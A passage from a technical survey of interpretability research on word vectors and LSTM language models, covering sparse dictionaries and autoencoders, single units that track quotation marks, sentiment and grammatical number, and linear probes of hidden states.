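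The sum alone does not determine its parts, just as 10 could be 7 + 3 or 6 + 4. What makes the problem solvable is that words share parts. The clothing sense of "tie" should be close to "shirt" and "jacket", so one dictionary vector can serve all three words. Arora and colleagues called these vectors atoms of discourse. Given the word vectors v_w, the task is to find m atoms A₁ to A_m of length 1, and coefficients α, that minimise

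Σ_w ‖v_w − Σ_j α_wj A_j‖²

with at most k of a word's coefficients different from zero. The double bars denote the length of a vector. The program alternates between choosing the best coefficients for the current atoms and improving the atoms for the current coefficients. If k were 1, this would be much like ordinary clustering. With a larger k, a word can belong to several clusters at once.

Arora and colleagues used 300-dimensional vectors from 3 billion words of Wikipedia, about 2,000 atoms and k = 5. The words nearest to the atoms for two ambiguous words were these:

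| Word | Nearest words to each of its five atoms |
|---|---|
| tie | trousers, blouse; season, teams; scoreline, goalless; wires, cables; operatic, soprano |
| spring | beginning, until; dampers, brakes; flower, flowers; creek, brook; humid, winters |

The opera atom for "tie" is a mistake, as the last one or two atoms often are. A larger k would add more atoms with small coefficients, which are hard to distinguish from noise.

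For a quantitative test, students described each of the 704 senses of 200 ambiguous words with eight related words. For "bat", one list included "nocturnal", "wing" and "cave", and another "hitting", "ball" and "cricket". The program then had to pick out a word's true senses from 20 lists. When it picked four, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English did about as well. The program's score doesn't depend on the atoms alone, because two thousand atoms are too few to distinguish all the senses in a dictionary, so the program also compared each list with the word's whole vector.

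### Whether people can interpret sparse dimensions

A single number in an ordinary word vector rarely has a clear meaning. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, built vectors in which most numbers are zero and none is negative. They tested these vectors with word intrusion, a task in which a person sees five words, four of which have high values on one dimension, and has to find the one that does not belong. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

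Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied the task to existing vectors after sparse coding. They minimised

Σ_w ‖v_w − D a_w‖² + λ Σ_w |a_w| + τ‖D‖²

The columns of D are the dictionary vectors, a_w is the list of coefficients for word w, and |a_w| is the sum of their absolute values. The second term penalizes nonzero coefficients instead of limiting their number, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The third term keeps the dictionary vectors from growing, since longer ones would allow smaller coefficients and so reduce the penalty. For GloVe, Faruqui and colleagues turned each word's 300 numbers into 3,000, of which 91% were zero. A word therefore still had about 270 nonzero coefficients on average, compared with at most five for Arora and colleagues.

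Three judges found the intruder 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones. The top words in one sparse dimension included "naval", "industrial", "technological" and "marine", while those in an original dimension included "combat", "guard", "honor" and "bow". The test covered only the dimensions with the highest variance, so the rest may be less clear. *Word Equations* (2020) reports 77% accuracy in a later experiment with vectors made by this method. The sparse vectors were also more useful, raising the average score over seven tasks and four kinds of vectors from 71.0 to 75.2.

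### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to reproduce the internal vectors of a larger one through a layer in which few units are active at a time. *SPINE* (2017) applied one to GloVe and word2vec vectors. Today researchers mostly use them on transformers. In the basic version, an encoder computes the coefficients a from an internal vector x, and a decoder adds up the dictionary vectors:

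a = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = D a + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ|a|, which is essentially the objective Faruqui and colleagues used. Researchers call the dictionary items features.

| | Arora and colleagues | Faruqui and colleagues | Sparse autoencoder for a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | one vector per word | one vector per word | one vector per occurrence of a word or part of a word |
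| Dictionary | about 2,000 items | 3,000 items for GloVe | often tens of thousands or more |
| Limit on coefficients | at most five | a price on their total size | a price, or a fixed number |
| How to find them | a search for each word | a search for each word | one pass through the encoder |
| Negative values | allowed but rare | allowed in the main version | excluded |

The encoder makes the method practical for billions of input vectors, but a single pass can miss a better combination that a search would find. The difference in input matters more for interpretation. A transformer's vector for "tie" differs from sentence to sentence, so a feature can depend on context in a way that an atom cannot. Researchers can also change a feature's coefficient and see how the transformer's output changes, whereas word2vec vectors do not feed into any further computation of this kind. But Arora and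 colleagues could test their method on invented words whose parts they knew, while nobody has a list of the true features of a large language model.

Barez and colleagues list several known faults of sparse autoencoders. Some features are never active, and others duplicate each other. A larger dictionary may split one concept into several narrower features. In absorption, a general feature does not activate on cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for animals might not activate on "dog" because "dog" has its own feature.

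The features found can also depend on the random starting values used in training. Arora and colleagues chose 2,000 atoms because repeated runs with different starting values gave largely the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports much less agreement in Llama 3 8B, a transformer language model, where only about 30% of the features in dictionaries of 131,000 items recurred across runs. The two results are not directly comparable, because the dictionaries differ greatly in size and describe different kinds of vectors. A feature that appears in only one run may still describe something real, since the same vectors can have several good decompositions. But the list of features from a single run is incomplete, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

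## What do individual units in LSTM language models respond to?

In LSTM language models, a few individual units each track a recognisable property of the text, such as whether the current character is inside quotation marks. The best-known one tracks whether a product review is favourable.

### Quotation marks, brackets and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and in Linux source code (6.2 million). Code suits this kind of study because its brackets follow strict rules, so anyone can check whether a unit tracks them. To examine a unit, they coloured each character of a passage by the tanh of the unit's cell value, from red at −1 to blue at +1.

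The patterns they found included these:

- a value that starts high on each line and falls slowly with every character until the line ends
- a unit that is on inside quotation marks
- a unit that is on inside the brackets after "if" in a program
- a unit that is on inside comments and quoted strings
- a value that grows as the code is indented more deeply

In one passage the quotation unit stayed on for about 230 characters. Training sent corrections back through at most 100 characters, so no correction could link the end of such a quotation to its beginning. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the unit developed on shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones.

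The LSTM equations allow a unit of this kind. In C, the language of the Linux code, the same character opens and closes a string, so the unit has to switch to its opposite value each time. Suppose that at a quotation mark the forget gate is 0 and the input gate is 1, that everywhere else it is the other way round, and that the output gate is always 1. Let the candidate value at a quotation mark be

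g_t = tanh(−4 h_{t−1})

Outside a quotation the cell value is −1, so h is tanh(−1) = −0.76. The next quotation mark gives a candidate of tanh(3.05), or about 1, which becomes the cell value until another quotation mark turns it back to −1. A real forget gate never quite reaches 1, so the value decays unless the input gate renews it. After 230 characters, a gate at 0.999 leaves 79% of the value and a gate at 0.99 leaves 10%.

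Karpathy and colleagues also recorded how often each gate was above 0.9 or below 0.1. Several units had forget gates that were almost always above 0.9. The researchers called these units nearly perfect integrators, meaning that they add up their inputs and lose little of the total. The 0.9 threshold is loose for that description, since a gate that stays at 0.9 halves the stored value in about seven characters.

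Most units had no pattern that a person could name. Karpathy estimated that about 5% were interpretable, but this was a rough impression rather than a count against a fixed criterion.

### Where the LSTM does better than counting

To find out whether the networks used distant text at all, Karpathy and colleagues compared them with an n-gram model that uses the previous 20 characters. Their results correspond to these perplexities per character:

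| Text | n-gram model | Best LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| *War and Peace* | 3.30 | 2.95 |
| Linux code | 2.43 | 2.32 |

The n-gram model took up 3 gigabytes, while the largest networks took up 11 megabytes. On *War and Peace*, using more than seven characters of context did not improve the n-gram model. Its smoothing method was designed for words, however, so a better count-based model of characters might narrow the gap with the networks.

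The LSTM's advantage over the n-gram model was largest on characters that depend on distant text. In the Linux code, these included brackets and whitespace. In *War and Peace*, the advantage was largest on line breaks, which come about every 70 characters. A unit that tracks line length would help to predict them. Karpathy and colleagues also show that the n-gram model did better on some digits and capital letters.

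The closing brace, which ends a block of code, was the clearest test because the matching opening brace can be hundreds of characters earlier. When the two were at most 20 characters apart, the LSTM assigned the closing brace only slightly more probability than the n-gram model did. At longer distances the n-gram model cannot use the opening brace, and the probability it assigned to the closing brace stayed roughly constant. The LSTM's advantage was clear at distances up to about 60 characters and then shrank slowly.

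These comparisons are good evidence that the network uses text more than 20 characters back, but they don't show that it stores this information in the units that Karpathy and colleagues displayed. Ablating the line-length unit and checking whether the network then misplaces line breaks would be a direct test, but the study didn't do this.

Long-range memory also explains little of the improvement in larger networks. Karpathy and colleagues counted an error whenever a model assigned the correct character a probability below 0.5. On *War and Peace*, their best LSTM made about 44,000 fewer errors than an LSTM with 1/26 as many parameters. Of those 44,000, about 36,000 were on characters that n-gram models could have predicted from at most the last nine characters.

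### Choosing units by eye

The best LSTM for *War and Peace* had three layers of 512 units, or 1,536 in all. If an unrelated unit has a chance of one in a thousand of seeming to follow some pattern in a passage, the chance that at least one unit will do so is

1 − 0.999^1536 = 0.79

A researcher who is willing to accept many kinds of pattern will find more of these coincidental matches. The quotation unit is probably not a coincidence, because it switches at quotation marks and holds its value over long stretches. A unit that only drifts upwards through a passage needs more checking.

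A coloured passage can also hide how often a unit is on elsewhere. Suppose that quotations make up 20% of a text, and that a unit is on for 95% of the characters inside them and 10% of those outside. The unit will look like a quotation detector in most passages, even though about 30% of the characters it is on for are outside quotations (8% of the whole text, compared with 19% inside). To measure this, a researcher has to state the hypothesis first, then count how often the unit is on inside and outside quotations in text that wasn't used to choose the unit.

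A unit that is easy to describe is not necessarily important to the network. In a word-level LSTM, *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) identified nine "controller" units, which have strong connections to the gates of other units, and ten "integrator" units, which keep information for a long time. Ablating the controllers lowered the probability of the correct next word much more than ablating nine random units did, but ablating the integrators lowered it less than ablating ten random units did.

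At the ends of sentences the order reversed, and the integrators mattered slightly more than random units. Averaging over all words would therefore have made the integrators seem unimportant.

### Searching for groups of units with LSTMVis

In Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, the starting point is a phrase instead of a unit. The program they describe displays the values of all units over a text. A user selects a phrase and sets a threshold, and the program picks out the units that are above the threshold throughout the phrase. The user can also require these units to be below it just before or just after. This made-up example uses a threshold of 0.3 and the phrase "a little prince":

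| Unit | saw | a | little | prince | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Units 1, 2 and 4 are on throughout the phrase. Requiring them to be off at "saw" leaves only units 1 and 4. The program then searches the rest of the text for stretches where both are on together, ranks them by how many of the selected units they share, and shows the top 50. If the user is right that these units respond to noun phrases, most of the 50 should be noun phrases. The program can show grammatical labels beside the matches, so the user can see whether the hypothesis needs changing.

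Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on an artificial language of nested brackets, where selecting a stretch at the fourth level of nesting returned other stretches at that level. They then used an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on newspaper text. Selecting "a very marked improvement" returned noun phrases that began with different words, and selecting a stretch that began with "has invited" returned mostly verb phrases.

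Strobelt and colleagues stress that the program can only suggest hypotheses, so they checked this one separately. They recorded which units were on for every multi-word phrase in a labelled part of the text, and a principal component analysis of these patterns separated noun phrases from verb phrases. The check covers far more than 50 hand-picked matches, but it did not include an untrained network for comparison. Such a network might also separate the phrases, because many noun phrases begin with "a" or "the", and Kolen had shown that even random networks group their states by recent input.

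Strobelt and colleagues rarely found a single unit with a clear meaning in networks trained on text, apart from units that responded to quotation marks, brackets and commas. Single units were much easier to interpret in a network trained on the chords of pop songs, where some switched on at the start of a standard progression and off when it resolved.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a much larger network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network had one layer of 4,096 units and predicted the text one byte at a time (in English, a byte is usually one character). It was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current input also changes how the previous state affects the next one. Training took a month on four graphics processors and used no star ratings.

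They then tested whether the network's state could help to classify other texts as positive or negative. They ran each text through the network, took the tanh of the 4,096 cell values after the last character, and trained a logistic regression on them. If x is this list of values and y is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, the regression chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

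−Σ log P(y | x) + λ Σ_j |w_j|, with P(1 | x) = σ(w · x + b)

The second term is an L1 penalty, the same kind that Faruqui and colleagues used to make word vectors sparse. A unit that barely improves the predictions gets a weight of exactly zero, because even a small weight would increase the penalty more than it reduced the prediction error.

The regression correctly classified 91.8% of sentences on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled sentences from film reviews. The previous best was 90.2%, by an ensemble of 30 models. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the regression needed only 232 labelled sentences to match that ensemble, which had used all 6,920. These scores come from a regression on all the units, but while training it the researchers noticed that it used surprisingly few of them, and that one unit was highly predictive by itself.

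They tested how well this unit alone could classify film reviews from the website IMDB as positive or negative. Its final values formed two peaks, one for each kind of review, and a cut-off between them classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly. Using all 4,096 units raised the accuracy to 92.88%. The best system at the time, which had been trained for the task, reached 94.09%.

The unit's value changes as the network processes a review. In a sentence complaining that most of something "got lost in the film", it fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence. It therefore reflects recent text more than the whole review. Donnelly and Roegiest showed in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* that this makes a classifier based on the final state easy to mislead. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence from the Stanford collection, the accuracy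 of a classifier that used all the units fell from 91.8% to 52.2%. Adding one word had little effect on the much longer IMDB reviews, but adding ten reduced accuracy to 50.3%. Averaging the cell values over the whole text largely prevented the problem.

Radford and colleagues did not know why the network represented sentiment in a single unit. One suggestion was that sentiment helps to predict the rest of a review. Another was that an LSTM tends to store a feature in a single unit because each cell value has its own gates. If the network spread sentiment over a hundred units, a hundred forget gates would have to stay open together to preserve it.

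At least the existence of such units does not depend on one training run. João Carvalho, a master's student at the University of Freiburg, trained an ordinary LSTM with 2,048 units on about 65 million of the reviews and found a unit that classified 80% of the Stanford sentences correctly, compared with 84.8% for all the units. Its values were negative for positive sentences, but the sign does not matter because the weights that use the unit can have the opposite sign too.

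### Fixing the unit's value during generation

To test whether the unit also affects the network's output, Radford and colleagues had the network write reviews with the unit held at +1 or −1 at every step. They printed five random samples for each setting. Those at +1 were mostly enthusiastic, and one began "Best hammock ever!" Those at −1 all contained complaints, though some also contained praise, such as "Great little item."

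The negative samples, written with the unit set to −1, are more informative than the positive ones. The training text had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews, so an unaltered network would also write mostly positive reviews. If five in six of its reviews were positive, it would write five positive ones in a row with a probability of (5/6)⁵, or 40%, and five negative ones with a probability of (1/6)⁵, or about 1 in 7,800. The samples at −1 are therefore fair evidence that the unit influences what the network writes.

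Radford and colleagues did not show how strongly or specifically the sentiment unit influences the generated text. They did not have people or a classifier rate a large number of samples, and they did not fix the values of other units for comparison. It is therefore unclear whether this unit controls sentiment more than others do, or whether fixing its value also makes the writing worse in other ways.

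### What the other 4,095 units contain

Radford and colleagues concluded from the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% that a single number represents almost all the information about sentiment that the network keeps. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this with the original network. They trained one classifier on all the units, one on the sentiment unit alone, and one on all the units except that one:

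| Test | All units | Sentiment unit only | Sentiment unit left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 88.52% | 91.87% |
| Short film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 87.52% | 84.52% | 86.96% |
| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 88.33% | 90.72% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.46% | 91.77% |

Leaving out the sentiment unit made almost no difference. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers for the Stanford sentences, each using 100 random units, and most did better than the sentiment unit alone. Some other single units did almost as well as the sentiment unit.

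About 100 random units together can match the sentiment unit because a classifier can add up many weak signals. If 100 units each indicated the right answer 60% of the time, and their errors were independent, a majority vote among them would be right about 98% of the time. Real units share many of their errors, so the gain is smaller. The sentiment unit is still unusual, since it takes about 100 others to match it, but other units also carry a good deal of information about sentiment.

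The original conclusion combined two claims. The first, that the other units add little to the sentiment unit, holds fairly well on IMDB, where they add 0.8 percentage points, but less well on the Stanford sentences, where the sentiment unit alone makes 39% more errors than all the units together. The last column of the table refutes the second claim, that the other units contain little information about sentiment. A gap of 0.58 points could not have supported that claim, because the gap would be just as small if the other units held a complete copy of the sentiment information.

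The L1 penalty can lead a regression to give zero weight to a unit that contains the same information as one it uses. Suppose one unit has the value s, which measures sentiment, and another has the value s/2. The regression can obtain s by giving the first unit a weight of 1 or the second a weight of 2. The penalty is half as large for the first option, so the regression uses the first unit and gives the second a weight of zero. Other searches for small sets of units can also leave out units that contain the same information. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that 368 of ELMo's 3,072 units identify parts of speech with 96.07% accuracy, compared with 96.45% for all of them. Those 368 units are enough for the task, but the rest may contain the same information.

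The re-examination does not overturn the 2017 findings that the network learned about sentiment from prediction alone and that one unit tracks it closely. Donnelly and Roegiest did not repeat the generation experiment, so their results are not evidence for or against the claim that the unit influences what the network writes.

They deleted the sentiment unit from the classifier's input after the network had finished running. During the run, the unit could still affect every other unit through the hidden state, so some of the information they found in the other units may have come from it. To find out, a researcher would have to ablate the unit while the network processes each review, as Lakretz and colleagues did with the units that track grammatical number, and then test what information the other units still contain.

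## How does an LSTM keep track of whether a subject is singular or plural?

Verb agreement is easier to test than sentiment, because grammar determines the right answer. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is nearer. Researchers call "cabinet" an attractor because it stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. To test a language model, they feed it the words up to the verb and compare the probabilities it gives to "is" and "are". The model passes if it gives the correct form the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

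### Training on agreement, training on prediction

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, introduced this test for networks trained on real text. They collected about 1.35 million sentence beginnings from Wikipedia and used 9% of them to train an LSTM with 50 units. They trained it to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, rather than to predict words, and it was wrong in only 0.83% of the test sentences.

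But most of those sentences are easy. A second network, which received only the common nouns of each sentence in order, had an error rate of only 4.2%. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network was wrong about 6% of the time and the nouns-only network 46.4%. The full network also depended heavily on small grammatical words. In sentences with one attractor, its error rate was 3.2% with no intervening relative clause, 9.9% with one that began with a word such as "that", and 25% with one that left that word out, as in "the landmarks this article lists here are".

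When Linzen and colleagues instead trained a network of the same size to predict the next word, its error rate rose to 6.78%, and it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. Its small size was only part of the reason, since Google's much larger 2016 language model, with 8,192 units in each of two layers, still got 28.5% of sentences with one attractor wrong, compared with 32.6% for the small model. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone is not enough for a network to learn this kind of grammar.

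In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) showed that the 2016 failure was due to the particular models tested, not to prediction as a training goal. They trained LSTM language models on Wikipedia in four languages. For each language, they tried 68 combinations of settings and kept the five models with the lowest perplexity. On the 2016 test sentences, their English model came close to the network trained directly on agreement. They could not say which difference from the earlier models mattered most, but suggested careful tuning. Across their models, those with lower perplexity also tended to handle agreement better.

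A model could pass the test without any grammar by learning which nouns go with which verbs, for example that "bark" goes with "dogs" rather than "neighbourhoods". Gulordava and colleagues therefore replaced every content word with a random word of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". At least three words separated the words that had to agree. The test covered subjects and verbs as well as other pairs, such as two verbs joined by a conjunction.

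| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences in the test | 119 | 41 | 373 | 442 |
| LSTM, original sentences | 92.1% | 81.0% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| LSTM, nonsense sentences | 85.5% | 74.1% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| 5-gram model, original sentences | 63.9% | 63.4% | 72.1% | 73.5% |
| 5-gram model, nonsense sentences | 52.8% | 43.4% | 61.7% | 56.8% |

The LSTMs lost 7 to 14 percentage points on nonsense sentences, so meaning helped them, but most of their accuracy did not depend on it. Native Italian speakers scored 94.5% on the original Italian sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, only two to three points above the model. The English scores are the least certain because there were only 41 original sentences, each worth 2.4 points, and some are ambiguous. In "if you have any questions or need", for example, "needs" would also fit, as a noun.

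### Finding and repairing a lost number

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained probes to predict whether the main verb was singular or plural from the English model's states at each word. The model has two layers of 650 units. Probes on the second layer's cell state were right 91% of the time in sentences where the model later chose the correct verb, and 65% of the time where it chose the wrong one. In the first layer, the figures were 76% and 58%.

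They then trained a separate probe for each position in the sentence and tested every probe at every position. In these sentences, the attractor was the third word after the subject and the verb was the sixth. The probe trained at the subject did poorly at later positions, but probes trained on the words between the subject and the verb mostly worked at one another's positions. The model thus records number in one form at the subject and in another, more stable form afterwards. Using only the probe trained at the subject would have wrongly suggested that the model had lost this information.

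In the sentences the model got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below 50%. A probe that is wrong more often than chance is picking up something, most likely the number of the attractor, although Giulianelli and colleagues describe these states as containing no information about number.

To test whether the weak start caused the errors, they stopped the model just after the subject, adjusted its states and let it continue. For a logistic probe p = σ(w · h + b), where p is the estimated probability that the verb is plural, an adjustment of this kind is

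h′ = h − 0.5 (p − y) w

Here y is 1 if the correct verb is plural and 0 if it is singular. If the subject is plural but the probe gives p = 0.3, the state moves by 0.35 w, towards "plural". This change raised the model's accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original English sentences, removing a third of the errors, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones, removing a sixth. Perplexity hardly changed. The method requires the right answer in advance, so it can't improve a model in ordinary use, but it shows that the information the probes found affects the model's choice of verb.

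### Two units out of 1,300

A probe combines hundreds of units, so its success does not show how many of them matter. Lakretz and colleagues ablated the units of the same English model one at a time and found two crucial ones, both in the second layer. Unit 776 is crucial for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. They built the test sentences from templates, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. A dash in the table means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

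| Example | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys greet | 100% | – | – |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| natural sentences from the 2016 test | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

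When an attractor came between the subject and the verb, removing one unit reduced the model's accuracy to about chance. The sentences in the second row have adverbs there and no competing noun, so unit 776 also matters when the verb is simply some distance from its subject.

When the verb is right next to the subject, the model does not need either long-range unit. Ten other units in the second layer, which Lakretz and colleagues call short-range units, also record number, but each switches to the number of the most recent noun. Ablating all ten hurt the model's performance on simple sentences more than ablating random sets of ten did. The long-range units nearly always held the right number even when the model chose the wrong verb, so the short-range units may cause some of the errors by outweighing the long-range ones.

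### One sentence, gate by gate

As "the boys near the car" passes through the model, the gates of unit 776 behave much like those in the made-up example of "boys near Paris":

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Effect on unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| boys | near 0 | open | the old value goes and a negative value, meaning "plural", enters |
| near | near 1 | low, but not shut | the value stays |
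| the | near 1 | near 0 | the value stays |
| car | near 1 | near 0 | "car" cannot overwrite the value, and the output gate opens |

The unit's weights to plural verb forms are negative, so its negative value makes "greet" more probable than "greets". Unit 988 works the same way for singular subjects, and at "boys" its input gate stays shut. When either unit holds a value, it also pushes the other's input and forget gates towards zero.

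The theoretical scheme that Lakretz and colleagues proposed did not include the slight delay before the input gate shuts after "boys". They suggest that the delay helps with compound nouns, whose second word carries the number. In "conservation refugees live", for example, a gate that shut immediately after "conservation" would block the plural information from "refugees".

These gates must receive some signal that "car" is not a new subject. To find its source, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure. They labelled each word with the number of phrases still open at that point, choosing the words so that this number did not simply grow with position in the sentence. A regression predicted the number well from the model's hidden state (R² = 0.85). Unit 1150 had one of the largest weights in the regression. Its value rises from the subject to the main verb and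 drops sharply afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb intervenes.

Unit 1150 has unusually strong connections to both number units. Its weights to their forget gates are 8 and 11 standard deviations above the average of the other weights into those gates, and its weights to their input gates are 16 and 7 standard deviations below average. A gate whose inputs add up to zero has a value of σ(0) = 0.5. For example, if unit 1150 added a made-up value of 4 to a forget gate's inputs, the gate would rise to 0.98, and if it subtracted 4 from an input gate's inputs, the gate would fall to 0.02. The value of unit 1150 at "boys" therefore helps set the gates at the next word, "near". When that value drops after the verb, the number units can store the number of a new subject.

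The evidence for the structure-tracking units is weaker than the evidence for the number units. Ablating all the structure-tracking units harmed agreement across an attractor more than ablating random groups did, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance in sentences like "the boys near the car greet". But ablating unit 1150 alone had no effect comparable to ablating a number unit, which suggests that other units also track structure. Lakretz and colleagues inferred unit 1150's control over the gates from its weights and timing, but did not test it by changing the unit's value and recording how the gates responded.

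### A prediction about nested sentences

If one or two units store the number of a distant subject, they should be unable to store the numbers of two subjects at once. Lakretz and colleagues tested this in a 2020 study, using Gulordava and colleagues' Italian model. In "the sons that the girl next to the boy loves avoid", the model has to keep the plural of "sons" for "avoid" while it keeps the singular of "girl" for "loves". Once the long-range units store the number of "sons", only the short-range units are left for "girl", and they switch to the number of the next noun. The model should therefore succeed on "avoid" but fail on "loves", even though "loves" is closer to its subject.

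They compared four constructions, given here in English:

| Construction | Example | The model on the second subject's verb |
|---|---|---|
| One after the other, short | the sons say that the boy loves | almost no errors |
| One after the other, long | the sons say that the girl next to the boy loves | almost no errors |
| Nested, short | the sons that the boy observes avoid | many errors, but better than chance |
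| Nested, long | the sons that the girl next to the boy loves avoid | worse than chance |

In the last construction, the model usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject, as it would if the long-range unit supplied the wrong noun's number. It did much better than chance on the outer verb. In the first two constructions, the unit returned to about zero after "say" and then stored the second subject's number, so it can track two subjects in succession.

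To test whether people make the same errors, researchers had 61 Italian students read such sentences one word at a time and press a key when they noticed a mistake. When the two subjects differed in number, the students missed more wrong forms of the inner verb than of the outer one, as the model's mechanism predicted. An explanation based on distance alone would predict the reverse. The second prediction was that people would find the inner verb significantly harder when a phrase separated it from its subject. The difference was in the predicted direction but not significant. In the long nested sentences, people stayed just above chance (p = 0.028), while the model fell below it.

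The agreement between people and the model is weaker evidence that they share a mechanism than it looks. Lakretz and colleagues note that an older theory of sentence processing, in which readers retrieve earlier words from memory by their features, also predicts that the inner verb will be harder. The tasks differed too, since the model predicted a verb and the students judged one they had already seen.

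### How general the mechanism is

The two units could be an accident of one model's random starting values. However, Lakretz and colleagues report that their main findings recurred when they retrained the English model with other starting values and settings. The Italian study examined 20 models that differed only in their starting values. In 19 of them, the most important unit's gates followed the pattern above. Seven of these models used one unit for both singular and plural, with a positive value for one and a negative value for the other.

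The Italian models depended less on any single unit. In the published model, removing the most important unit reduced accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor from 94% to 75%. No single ablation in any of the 20 models brought accuracy down to chance, though removing two units did on average. With more units removed, the models predicted a singular verb in most of these sentences, so singular seems to be the default and the long-range units seem mainly to override it. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found signs of the same default in the English model with a different method. The Italian models also had a few units that carried gender from a noun to a distant adjective.

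All these models are LSTMs of the same general design, trained on Wikipedia. Researchers tested agreement in four languages but traced it to single units in only two, and they looked for units that track sentence structure only in English. Lakretz and colleagues suspect, as Radford and colleagues did for sentiment, that the LSTM's gates make such specialised units more likely to form. Other kinds of network might spread information about number over many units.

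### Grammar or shortcut

An LSTM could behave like this by following a rule of thumb. *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (Linzen and Leonard, 2018) compared the errors of 384 people with those of LSTMs. Both made more errors when an attractor was present, especially a plural one. But people made slightly fewer errors after a relative clause ("the demo tape that promoted the rock singers") than after a prepositional phrase ("the demo tape from the popular rock singers"), whereas the networks made many more. Networks with 1,000 units were wrong 24% of the time when a relative clause with a plural attractor followed a singular subject.

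The reason seems to be that the networks had learned to expect short relative clauses. After "the lion that the tigers", the next verb must be plural to agree with "tigers". When Linzen and Leonard lengthened this to "the lion that the extremely hungry tigers", the networks more often predicted a singular verb to agree with "lion", as if the clause were already over. These networks had a single layer and were trained directly on agreement, so the language models may not have the same problem.

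The Italian sentences can rule out the simplest shortcut for the language models, which would be to remember the first noun, while the English templates cannot because their first noun is always the subject. After "the sons say that", the number unit stops storing the number of "sons" and stores that of the next subject, but in the nested sentences it still stores the number of "sons" after the inner verb. The model must therefore distinguish a verb that completes the main clause from one that belongs to a clause inside it, which requires some record of sentence structure.

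The LSTM's mechanism is still not a general grammar, because it can track only one distant subject at a time, whereas a general procedure would also handle a second dependency nested inside the first. Lakretz and colleagues leave open whether people differ from the LSTM in kind or only in degree. People can follow two nested dependencies with effort, but three are nearly impossible.

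## What does it prove that a classifier can read a property from a hidden state?

Giulianelli and colleagues decoded a subject's number from an LSTM's states and also found that changing those states changed the model's choice of verb. Many other probing studies of the time reported only how accurately a probe could decode a property. High accuracy may mean that the model has computed the property, or that the probe has learned to compute it from the words.

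### How to build a probe

A typical study looks for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. The probe learns from a frozen model's vectors for about 40,000 newspaper sentences, in which people have labelled every word with one of 45 tags, and the researcher tests it on other sentences. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which predicts the tag from the word's vector h:

P(tag | h) = softmax(A h + b)

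Training adjusts only A and b. One layer of ELMo has 1,024 numbers per word, so A contains 45 × 1,024 = 46,080 weights. A more powerful probe adds a hidden layer of its own, and with 1,000 hidden units it has more than a million weights.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) traces probing back to work on word vectors. In 2015, Arne Köhn and others used linear classifiers to extract properties such as part of speech, gender and tense from vectors like those of word2vec. A year later, Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight applied probes to the inner layers of a translation network to test whether it had learned the grammar of the source language.

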